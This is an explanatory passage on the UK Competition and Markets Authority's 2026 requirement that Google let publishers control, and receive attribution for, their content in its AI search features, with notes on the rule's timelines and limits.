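Many companies still choose for themselves whether to show sources. Creative Commons cites a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading models with web search had no attribution. In the UK, Google no longer has this choice for publishers' content in its search service. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had given Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to set rules for it. On 3 June 2026, the CMA required Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and to publish clear information about how it uses that content (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026).

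The CMA announced at the same time that Google must properly attribute publishers' content, and that publishers can keep their content out of features such as AI Overviews, which Pew studied. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* explains that the attribution must include an easy-to-spot link, and that Google must give publishers data on how people engage with their material in AI features. Those data could show whether more prominent links raise the 1% click rate that Pew found.

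Some of the controls will take longer. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google needs nine months to let publishers opt out page by page, a period that would end in March 2027 if it began with the decision. The requirement also does not settle whether publishers will be paid. In January, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) said the regulator would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to do more about fair terms for content.

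The requirement applies to Google's search service, so it doesn't oblige other companies' chatbots or a city's permit assistant to show sources. It may also make some answers harder to check. If a newspaper that investigated permit delays opts out, an AI summary can no longer cite its report and may rely on a weaker page. A reader who sees only the summary won't know that a better source exists.
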